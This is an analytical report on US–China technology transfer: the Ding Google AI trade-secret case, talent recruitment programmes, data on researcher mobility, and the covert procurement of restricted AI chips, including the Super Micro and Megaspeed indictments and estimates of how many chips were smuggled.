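Half of the verdict was then set aside because of the dates. Ding had finished the uploads by the spring of 2023, and the evidence about the state came from months later. Chhabria told prosecutors it was a "real stretch" to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October. They answered that Ding could have had the plan from the start. They also argued that his download of the files to his own computer in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria replied that they had never told the jury that the download was a theft.

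On 20 August 2026 he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his reasons. The trial had produced no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give secrets to anyone in it. At most, by late 2023 Ding wanted to "make money off the Chinese government".

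This ruling depends partly on how prosecutors presented their case. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial with a few sentences about the December download, so it remains unclear whether a better-argued case would have succeeded. Prosecutors might also argue that a government benefits from buying a better supercomputer, even if the seller cares only about the money.

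A broader disagreement is over whether supplying a private Chinese company amounts to supplying the Chinese state. ITIF points to a 2017 law that obliges Chinese organisations to assist with intelligence work, and assumes that any expertise a Chinese entity obtains will support the country's military. On that view it hardly matters that Ding's partners were private. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* disagrees, holding that a commercial recipient in China is not the government of China. ITIF's argument supports export controls or better security, because it concerns what the Chinese state could later demand. A criminal court has to decide what one defendant intended, and a law that applies to every Chinese company is weak evidence of that.

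Prosecutors have met this test in other cases. The Second Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, a General Electric engineer, for conspiracy to commit economic espionage. Zheng had joined China's Thousand Talents programme, and prosecutors showed that he and his partners intended to use GE's turbine secrets to benefit state-linked Chinese companies and universities. He was sentenced to two years in prison.

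### Ding's sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September 2026 to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). By comparison, Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole technology for detecting missile launches, received 46 months in prison and a $100,000 fine (Department of Justice, *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*).

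The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage convictions, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his theft convictions. In the government's appeal, the court will decide whether any rational jury could have found the necessary intent. If so, it can restore the verdict without another trial.

In October 2026, before the appeals were decided, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to the incubator. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the act "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures. The ministry said that China's progress in AI came from long-term research and investment and had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets. As in the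 Jinhua case, officials could punish a company without proving wrongdoing in court.

### AI engineers who took files to other companies

Other cases against staff at AI companies mostly concern rivalry between firms. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving cars, took thousands of files before he left in 2016, and Uber bought his new company soon afterwards. He pleaded guilty to stealing one document and received a prison sentence of 18 months, longer than Ding's. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it.

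Xiaolang Zhang worked on Apple's self-driving car project and was about to join XPeng, a private Chinese car maker, when agents arrested him at an airport in 2018. He pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and received a few months in prison. Prosecutors did not charge him with helping the Chinese state.

The developers of large language models have mostly gone to civil courts. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying secrets about its Grok model before taking a job at OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI for recruiting several xAI employees. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the second suit because xAI had described misconduct by its former employees but none by OpenAI, though the judge allowed xAI to refile. This is a commercial version of the problem in Ding's case, since an employee's theft does not prove that the new employer wanted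 it.

That same month, US prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing trade secrets, alleging that they took files on processor security from Google and other companies and sent some to Iran. The prosecutors did not charge them with economic espionage, despite the alleged transfer to a hostile country.

### The China Initiative and what reaches a court

Court records are good evidence that a particular person took particular files, but much weaker evidence of how common such thefts are, because the number of cases depends on where investigators look and what prosecutors choose to charge.

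The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018, on the day it announced the charges against Jinhua, to counter economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the initiative, with more than 150 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese funding or posts from universities and US agencies, which may be an offence but is not theft.

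About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been found guilty by then. Many of the rest were in China, where US police could not arrest them, and other cases were still going on. But several of the best-known cases against academics collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, in September 2021 after a jury had failed to agree on a verdict. Prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. A judge threw out most of the convictions of Franklin Tao, a chemist in Kansas, and an appeals court overturned the last one in 2024. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, was convicted of lying about his role in the Thousand Talents programme and of tax offences, but nobody accused him of passing on secrets.

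The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said it had created a harmful impression of bias, though he had found no sign that prejudice had motivated the prosecutors. Almost 90 per cent of the defendants in MIT Technology Review's count were of Chinese heritage. Some of that follows from the initiative's purpose, but investigating one group more than another can also distort the record. Suppose two groups of engineers are the same size and each includes ten thieves. If investigators check 40 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, they can expect to catch four thieves in the first and one in the second. Court records would then make the first group look four times as dishonest, although the two groups have the same proportion of thieves.

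Court records can also understate theft. ITIF warned in November 2025 that changed priorities at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had weakened the government's ability to detect Chinese theft. If so, a fall in prosecutions might reflect fewer agents looking rather than less theft. Companies may also prefer not to report thefts that would embarrass them, and hackers working from China almost never stand trial. The five Chinese military officers whom the United States charged in 2014 with hacking American companies have never appeared in a US court.

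In July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped its 15-year-old case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company accused of obtaining DuPont's process for making a white pigment. Walter Liew, who sold the process to Pangang companies, had already been sentenced to 15 years in prison. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, an analysis by the US law firm Sidley, says criminal courts are often the hardest and most expensive place to get a result, and suggests civil suits and trade measures as alternatives.

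Trials also rarely show whether stolen technology was useful. The crime is complete once the thief has taken the secret, so prosecutors need not prove that anyone built anything with it, and a successful investigation often stops the recipient from trying. The CXMT case is unusual because the recipient had already brought a product to market. The public court record still contains no comparable example for AI. Ding transferred files to his own accounts and computer, but the reported evidence does not show a working system at Zhisuan.

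Western operations in China leave far less of a record. China's security ministry sometimes announces that it has caught people selling secrets to foreign intelligence services, but Chinese courts usually hear such cases in secret, so outsiders cannot examine the evidence or tell whether the accused took technology, passed on political information or did nothing.

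## Career data: talent programmes and the movement of AI researchers

Most recruitment breaks no law, so it leaves no court record. But researchers usually list their employer on their papers, so anyone with a large database of papers can track their moves between countries. Scholars have used such data to study China's talent programmes, the departure of Chinese scientists from the United States and the staff of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers.

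### How the talent programmes work

The Chinese Communist Party's personnel department launched the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008 to bring leading scientists to China. The senior branch was mainly for people under 55 who held professorships or similar posts abroad. They could move full-time, or keep their foreign job and spend at least two months a year in China. A full-time recruit typically received a one-off award of 1 million yuan (about $150,000 at the time), on top of a salary and research money from the host institution.

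The Young Thousand Talents branch, which began in 2010, had stricter terms. Recruits were typically under 40 and had to move to China full-time. The organisers made more than 3,500 offers between 2011 and 2017, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). Foreigners could apply, but the scheme mostly attracted Chinese researchers who had earned graduate degrees abroad.

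Some part-time posts paid very well. Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist later convicted of lying about his role in China's Thousand Talents Plan, had a contract with Wuhan University of Technology for up to $50,000 a month, living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. In return, he was to train young staff, apply for patents and publish in the university's name.

After US investigators took an interest in the plan in 2018, its organisers stopped publishing recruits' names and Chinese institutions avoided mentioning it. Recruitment continued under other labels. Reuters reported in 2023 that a programme called Qiming, which the industry ministry oversaw, offered recruits, including chip specialists, housing subsidies and signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). In 2021, China's main science foundation also began a scheme for young researchers returning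 from overseas. The secrecy makes these successor programmes hard to evaluate, so the best evidence on results comes from people who returned more than ten years ago.

### Where recruitment becomes a grey-zone method

Recruitment becomes a grey-zone method when someone hides part of the arrangement or asks the recruit for more than her skill. A professor may conceal a second post from the agency that funds her research. A recruiter may ask a candidate to bring an employer's files, or to describe an unpublished project at the interview. A company may hide its ownership from the authorities and sometimes from the people it hires. By contrast, an engineer who answers an advertisement, resigns and moves to Beijing has done nothing covert, even if the Chinese government pays her a bonus.

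US law makes a similar distinction for publicly funded research. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from federally funded projects. A programme counts as malign if it is linked to China or one of a few other countries and its contracts require recruits to transfer intellectual property without permission, conceal the arrangement or enlist other researchers. The restriction does not apply to engineers at private AI companies that have no federal grants. Those companies have to rely on confidentiality agreements and trade secret law. California, where most of the leading US developers are based, does not enforce most contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor.

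The line is hardest to apply to what people remember. An engineer may know that her old employer spent months on a training method that failed. She can save her new employer those months by advising against the method, without copying a file or naming the old project. A court would struggle to distinguish that advice from ordinary professional judgement.

### Who accepted the Young Thousand Talents offers

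*Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023) compares 399 scientists who accepted the scheme's offer and moved to China with 73 who declined, drawn from its first four cohorts (2011 to 2013). SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, gives the study's figures for both groups before the move in its summary, *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*.

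| Before the move | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants a year | $4,439 | $30,365 |
| Rank among early-career US scientists with Chinese surnames | Top 15% | Top 10% |

The two groups published at fairly similar rates, but most of those who refused already ran their own research, while most of those who accepted were working in someone else's laboratory. Top researchers also expected less administrative interference in the West, according to SCMP's *China's return incentive scheme lures young scientists*.

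Shi and colleagues matched each returnee with scientists who had similar education and early output but stayed at universities abroad. After returning, the returnees published 27 per cent more papers than these peers and were last author, the position that usually marks the head of the laboratory, on 2.4 times as many. After adjustment for funding and team size, the last-author ratio fell to 1.4. Most of the advantage therefore seems to have come from the money and students that China provided, and it was larger in chemistry and the life sciences, which need costly laboratories.

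Matching cannot rule out every other explanation. Someone who accepts such an offer may be more ambitious than a colleague with the same record, and might have done better anywhere. The study also counts only public papers, so it provides little evidence about whether anyone carried secrets home. It does suggest that such schemes appeal most to able people who do not yet have an independent position. At an AI company, these are unlikely to be the people who know most about its unpublished methods. Meta reportedly offered a few leading AI researchers more than $100 million each in 2025, far more than a Qiming bonus.

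### The China Initiative and departures from the United States

Talent programmes attract scientists to China, and pressure in the United States may also drive them there. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) looked for an effect of this pressure after the Justice Department began the China Initiative in 2018. They searched more than 2.3 million papers for people with Chinese surnames who first published from a US institution and later from one abroad.

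SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?* reports that the published version of the study found 19,955 such departures between 2010 and 2021. Over that period, the annual number rose from 900 to 2,621, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 per cent. That means about 430 scientists went there in 2010 and about 1,760 in 2021. Departures rose by 75 per cent after the initiative began.

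Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, because departures were already rising. If the 75 per cent compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018, which implies growth of nearly 7 per cent a year since 2010. At that rate about 1,800 would have left in 2021, roughly 800 fewer than did. The initiative may account for many of those 800, but the pandemic, hostility towards Asians in the United States and better-funded Chinese universities could also have contributed. Those who left are also a small share of the total, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of scientists of Chinese descent prefer to stay.

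Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying for them, mostly because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. Yet 89 per cent wanted to contribute to US leadership in science.

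These percentages are probably too high for the whole population. The survey did not use a random sample, and Xie and colleagues conducted it for an organisation that academics had founded in response to the case against Gang Chen of MIT. Frightened people may have been more willing to answer, and Xie and colleagues warn that the likely biases exaggerate the initiative's effect. Respondents who had thought about leaving also may not go on to leave.

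Even so, the combined evidence makes it likely that the United States lost some scientists because of the China Initiative, including a few in AI. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced in 2019 that he would return to China and later became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. An article that circulated widely on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending such people home. Other scientists stayed but became more cautious. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* links investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, to lower output among scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the Science journals, wrote that investigators had found very little evidence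 of trade secrets going to China. If so, the initiative may have moved more knowledge to China than it prevented from going there.

### How many leading AI researchers leave

AI researchers have stayed more often than these figures might suggest. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) sampled 675 authors with papers accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Because the sample is so small, the true share going to China could plausibly be between 5 and 18 per cent.

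Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took leadership roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and now runs Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. His case shows the limit of counting returnees, since one in a hundred can start a company that competes with the American leaders.

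Sheehan and Zhuang think more Chinese researchers are choosing to stay at home. Researchers from China made up 29 per cent of the conference's authors in 2019 and nearly half in 2022. Over the same period, the share of sampled authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 per cent, while the share at US institutions fell from 59 to 42 per cent.

The United States was still gaining many AI researchers from China. Among top AI researchers at US institutions, the share with a first degree from China rose from 27 per cent in 2019 to 38 per cent in 2022 (the 2022 figure is from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*). Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, calls this a "capture effect" and argues that restrictions on Chinese students would hurt the United States more than China. The United States attracted these researchers openly, through its universities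 and high salaries, and did not need a programme like Operation Paperclip.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek's R1 model caused US technology shares to fall in January 2025 and led people to ask where its developers had acquired their skills. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) used OpenAlex, a public database of research, to trace the researchers who wrote the company's first five major papers. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published Zegart and Johnston's update, which covers seven papers.

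| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors on the papers | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

In the first study, 31 of the 49 authors with US experience had spent only a year there. Of the 28 core team members with known affiliations, 14 had worked or studied outside China. In the update, only ten of the 31 people on all seven papers had spent their whole careers in China. Foreign experience was therefore more common in the core team than among all authors, so DeepSeek looks somewhat less home-grown than it does in the overall figures.

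Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains researchers and then fails to keep them. Their data cannot support this conclusion because they selected people who had written papers for DeepSeek, and a researcher who stayed in California to work for Google would hardly ever appear in that sample. Among the internationally mobile authors, 70.3 per cent ended up in China, as one would expect of a Chinese company's staff. Sheehan and Zhuang selected people who were already in the United States and tracked them over time, so their figure of 87 per cent is a much better measure of how many stay.

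The records may also combine people who share a name. The US institutions in the first study include a children's hospital, a cancer centre and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, all unlikely employers for language-model engineers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is recorded as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although he is known to have studied and built his career in China. Another author, Minghua Zhang, is listed as having spent more than a decade at Stony Brook University in New York, where an atmospheric scientist of that name has long worked. Mistakes like these add foreign posts to the records of researchers who never left China, so the true share of entirely Chinese careers may be well above 55 per cent. But OpenAlex can also miss an internship or degree abroad that produced no paper.

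### Senior moves and China's travel limits

The best-documented senior moves of 2025 were from the United States to China. Wu Yonghui, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance early that year to lead its basic AI research. In December Tencent named Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, as its chief AI scientist. Both men would have known things that their American employers had not published. Neither is known to have been accused of taking files.

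It is hard to find an equally senior researcher who left a Chinese AI company for an American one in 2025 or 2026. The nearest case is Meta's agreement to buy Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, for about $2 billion. Beijing later forced Meta to undo the deal. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg reporting, the purchase increased Chinese officials' fears of losing technology and talent.

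Since early 2026, China has required some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before going abroad. In September, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Huang (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, notes that this is not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether the rule covers every restricted employee's family. Beijing had long applied similar limits to managers of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields.

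National rules that took effect in China on 15 September allow the authorities to stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology import and export rules and may endanger "industrial or technological security". The State Council, China's cabinet, said the rules protect national sovereignty, security and development. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the terms are vague and that outsiders will learn how broadly they apply only from actual cases.

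These limits suggest that Beijing also believes valuable knowledge leaves with people. They may backfire, as the China Initiative seems to have done. Bloomberg noted that ambitious engineers may now have to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving. Graduates who expect to lose the freedom to travel later in their careers have a reason to leave while they still can. Samuel Slater evaded Britain's ban on the emigration of textile workers by hiding his trade.

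### Covert hiring of chip engineers in Taiwan

Taiwan offers the best evidence of recruitment that is clearly covert. According to BusinessLIVE's *Taiwan targets firms allegedly poaching semiconductor engineers* (2022), a Chinese company may lawfully employ a Taiwanese engineer, but it may not do business or hire in Taiwan without government approval. Few companies in sensitive fields can expect to get that approval. Some therefore register a shell company in a third country, or have a non-Chinese person set up the business, and recruit under its name. They may offer five to ten times the average salary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan cracks down on tech businesses with illegal Chinese ownership*.

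In March 2025 Taiwanese investigators said that SMIC, China's largest chip maker, had set up a subsidiary near Taiwan's main chip centre to try to hire engineers, and that the subsidiary claimed to be from Samoa (Reuters' *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*). A year later they announced an investigation of 11 Chinese firms. Wen-Yee Lee of Reuters reported that more than 185 agents had searched 49 places as part of it. By August 2026 they were investigating 17 firms and had searched 64 places and interviewed 114 people, according to BSS's *Taiwan probes 17 China-funded firms over high-tech talent poaching* (2026).

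Gear Live (2026) reports that in six years Taiwanese investigators completed 166 cases of technology companies suspected of hiding Chinese ties. They also closed 67 trade-secret investigations linked to China. The news site Rest of World found court records for 36 of the 166 cases, and all 36 ended in convictions for operating without approval. Of those 36 companies, 33 did research or designed chips. The number of convictions may be higher, because Taiwanese courts publish nothing on a case until they reach a judgment.

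The convictions prove that the companies hid their identities, but the courts did not need to find that any engineer had brought a secret. Even a company that wants only general skill has a motive to hide, since it cannot hire openly. Penalties also seem modest beside the salaries on offer. In October 2026 prosecutors asked for 18 months in prison for a man accused of running an unregistered office for a Chinese chip firm (Focus Taiwan, *Man indicted for running unregistered office for Chinese chip firm*, 2026). Trade secret cases are more serious and much rarer. In July prosecutors charged four former TSMC employees in one such case (Chen, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*, 2026).

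### General skill or secrets

For AI, the career data mostly support the view that recruitment transfers general skill. The first DeepSeek study lists 65 US institutions where authors had supposedly studied or worked. Most are universities, and the list includes Google and Intel but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. A student who spends a year at an American university learns research methods that the university is trying to spread, and gets little access to a company's unpublished training recipes. Even the few people who come straight from a leading company bring knowledge that soon goes out of date, and they need time to adapt it to a new employer's chips and software.

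Home-trained staff also contributed more to DeepSeek's success than returnees did, at least by number. Bloomberg likewise reported that much of China's AI elite had developed since ChatGPT appeared, mostly at Chinese companies. But home-trained researchers still had access to American knowledge. They could all read American papers and use open American software, and many Chinese AI researchers worked at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, which a database sorted by country would normally count as Chinese.

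This evidence is limited because it counts every author equally. One experienced person who can tell a company which of ten expensive experiments to skip may be worth more than fifty capable graduates, but career records would show only a change of employer. To detect a transfer of secrets, investigators would need to see the new employer adopt an unpublished method soon after the recruit arrived. South Korean prosecutors say they found something like this at the memory maker CXMT. Nobody has published comparable evidence for an AI developer, and it would be harder to find because several companies often discover the same training method independently within months of each other.

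## Trade data and indictments: the covert procurement of AI chips

Buying chips leaves more records than recruiting people does, because someone has to order the chips, pay for them, declare them to customs and find a building with enough power to run them. Prosecutors, journalists and analysts have used these records to argue that restricted AI chips reach China in large numbers. The total is much less certain, because it includes shipments that nobody detected.

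### What the United States restricts

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted AI chips in October 2022. Its rule covered chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast connections to other chips, which developers need to train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia, the leading supplier, responded with the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, which did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections.

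In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, which put both chips out of Chinese buyers' reach. Nvidia then designed the H20. It has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of the H200, a close relative of the H100, but it moves data in and out of memory quickly, so it is much better at running finished models than at training new ones.

| Chip | Legal to sell to China until | Estimated Chinese purchases | In H100-equivalents |
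|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The estimates come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology. They convert chips to H100-equivalents using only peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which undervalues the H20. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running models, yet 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

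US policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The US government restricted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July, after which China limited H20 imports. In December 2025, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the US government said it would let companies sell China some better chips, including the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20. Chinese companies had bought no H200s by April 2026. Companies still could not sell China Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200.

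Until late 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent a chip in a foreign data centre that it was not allowed to import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to stop this. A guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that since 19 November exporters have needed a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already provided that much have 90 days to get a licence.

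The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts buyers headquartered in the US. It repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about past rentals contestable, so lawyers may still dispute whether those rentals were legal.

### The usual route

Chinese developers' demand for US chips gives smugglers a strong incentive. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 whose training hardware was public. Only two had been trained on Chinese chips. US chips were faster and more plentiful, and had more mature software.

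Most of the indictments describe a diversion through a third country. A broker with a customer in China finds or creates a company in the third country to order servers (computers that usually hold eight AI chips each), supposedly for the company's own use. A shipping firm then repacks the servers and sends them on under a false description, and the broker delivers them to the customer or sells them to a dealer. Toshiba's milling machines also reached the Soviet Union under false papers, but those papers misdescribed the machines, while the server orders misstate who will use them.

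CNAS distinguishes two smuggling methods. Some smugglers use shell companies to buy fairly small quantities of chips from resellers. Others set up real cloud companies, buy large quantities directly from server makers, and send part of each order to China. A cloud company is a good front because it has an ordinary reason to buy thousands of chips and can show inspectors a working data centre.

Smugglers sometimes use crude false labels to disguise shipments. Chinese sellers told reporters that they labelled shipments as tea or toys. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted AI servers worth $12.2 million that were declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

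Sellers hardly need to hide the last step, because selling these chips is legal inside China. CNAS found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. But C4ADS used Chinese government records, in which private AI companies would rarely appear.

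Beijing regards the US controls as a misuse of national security as a justification and has no reason to enforce them. The CIA also used front buyers in the 1960s to buy Soviet titanium for its spy planes.

### The Super Micro servers and Megaspeed

The largest case became public in March 2026, when US prosecutors charged three men over servers from Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member of the company, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the prosecutors' account, which no court has yet tested.

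Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company put the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The conspirators arranged the scheme through encrypted messages, including how many servers to order and where in China to send them.

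Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The US government had just restricted the H20, which may have made Chinese buyers more eager.

To get past Super Micro's own compliance staff, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replica servers where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Some of the replicas were in a rented warehouse during a Super Micro audit in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. If the account is true, one of Super Micro's founders was deceiving the company.

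The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers Company-1 bought, and prosecutors have not said exactly how much of it reached China. They say that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth reached China.

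On 8 December 2026 prosecutors widened the case by charging Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) also alleges that the defendants diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its customers. Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, reports that Shao is accused of financing the purchases and coordinating the shipments to China. He allegedly used his own companies to hide the real buyers. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Liaw is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives.

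Journalists had raised doubts about Megaspeed before prosecutors did. From 2023 to November 2025, the company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or some may have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit. C4ADS examined Megaspeed's complicated ownership and concluded that the people behind it may have ties to China.

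The charges do not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part. Huang told a Senate committee in early December that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". This defence is less convincing for Megaspeed, because press reports cited by Epoch AI name Nvidia as one of Megaspeed's direct suppliers. Nvidia eventually put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list.

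Huang has also admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed until 2025 and whom some US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. The New York Times, citing US intelligence sources, reported that several Megaspeed executives had been in direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. The reported contact does not prove that the agency ordered the purchases, and the defendants are charged with smuggling and export violations, not espionage.

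### What the other cases prove

Few of the alleged schemes have led to a conviction. The Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes 1,776 H100s to that case. In 2026, prosecutors accused three men of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company to ship to China through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Taiwanese prosecutors have charged a manager at Nvidia. These charges, like those in the Super Micro case, are still allegations.

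Epoch AI added up all the public allegations of diverted or missing chips through the end of 2025 and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up about nine-tenths of that total, and Hao Global's guilty plea covers less than 1 per cent.

The total may also count some servers twice. When Epoch AI compiled its list in April 2026, Company-1 and Megaspeed appeared to be separate companies with different suppliers, but the December indictment alleges that the Super Micro defendants also obtained servers for Megaspeed.

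### Estimating what nobody detected

The best-known early estimate, by CNAS, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a plausible value for each uncertain input, such as the number of front companies or the size of their orders, and calculates a total. The computer repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is. At the median, smuggled chips provided 10 per cent of the training compute that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

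CNAS used the online listings as a rough comparison. Among sellers who disclosed their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips per server listing, which implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers have reason to exaggerate, and several may advertise the same stock.

Epoch AI's estimate combines two calculations. One begins with chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and the other with dealers selling them in China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

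A simplified version of the diversion calculation is

S = aD / p

where D is the compute in known cases that probably reached China, a is a discount for inaccurate reports, and p is the share of all diversion that somebody detects. Suppose three-quarters of the Super Micro servers arrived, half of Megaspeed's missing chips did, and all the chips in the smaller cases did. D is then about 190,000 H100-equivalents. With Epoch AI's middle values of 80 per cent for a and 25 per cent for p, the total is about 610,000. The full model gives a median of 530,000.

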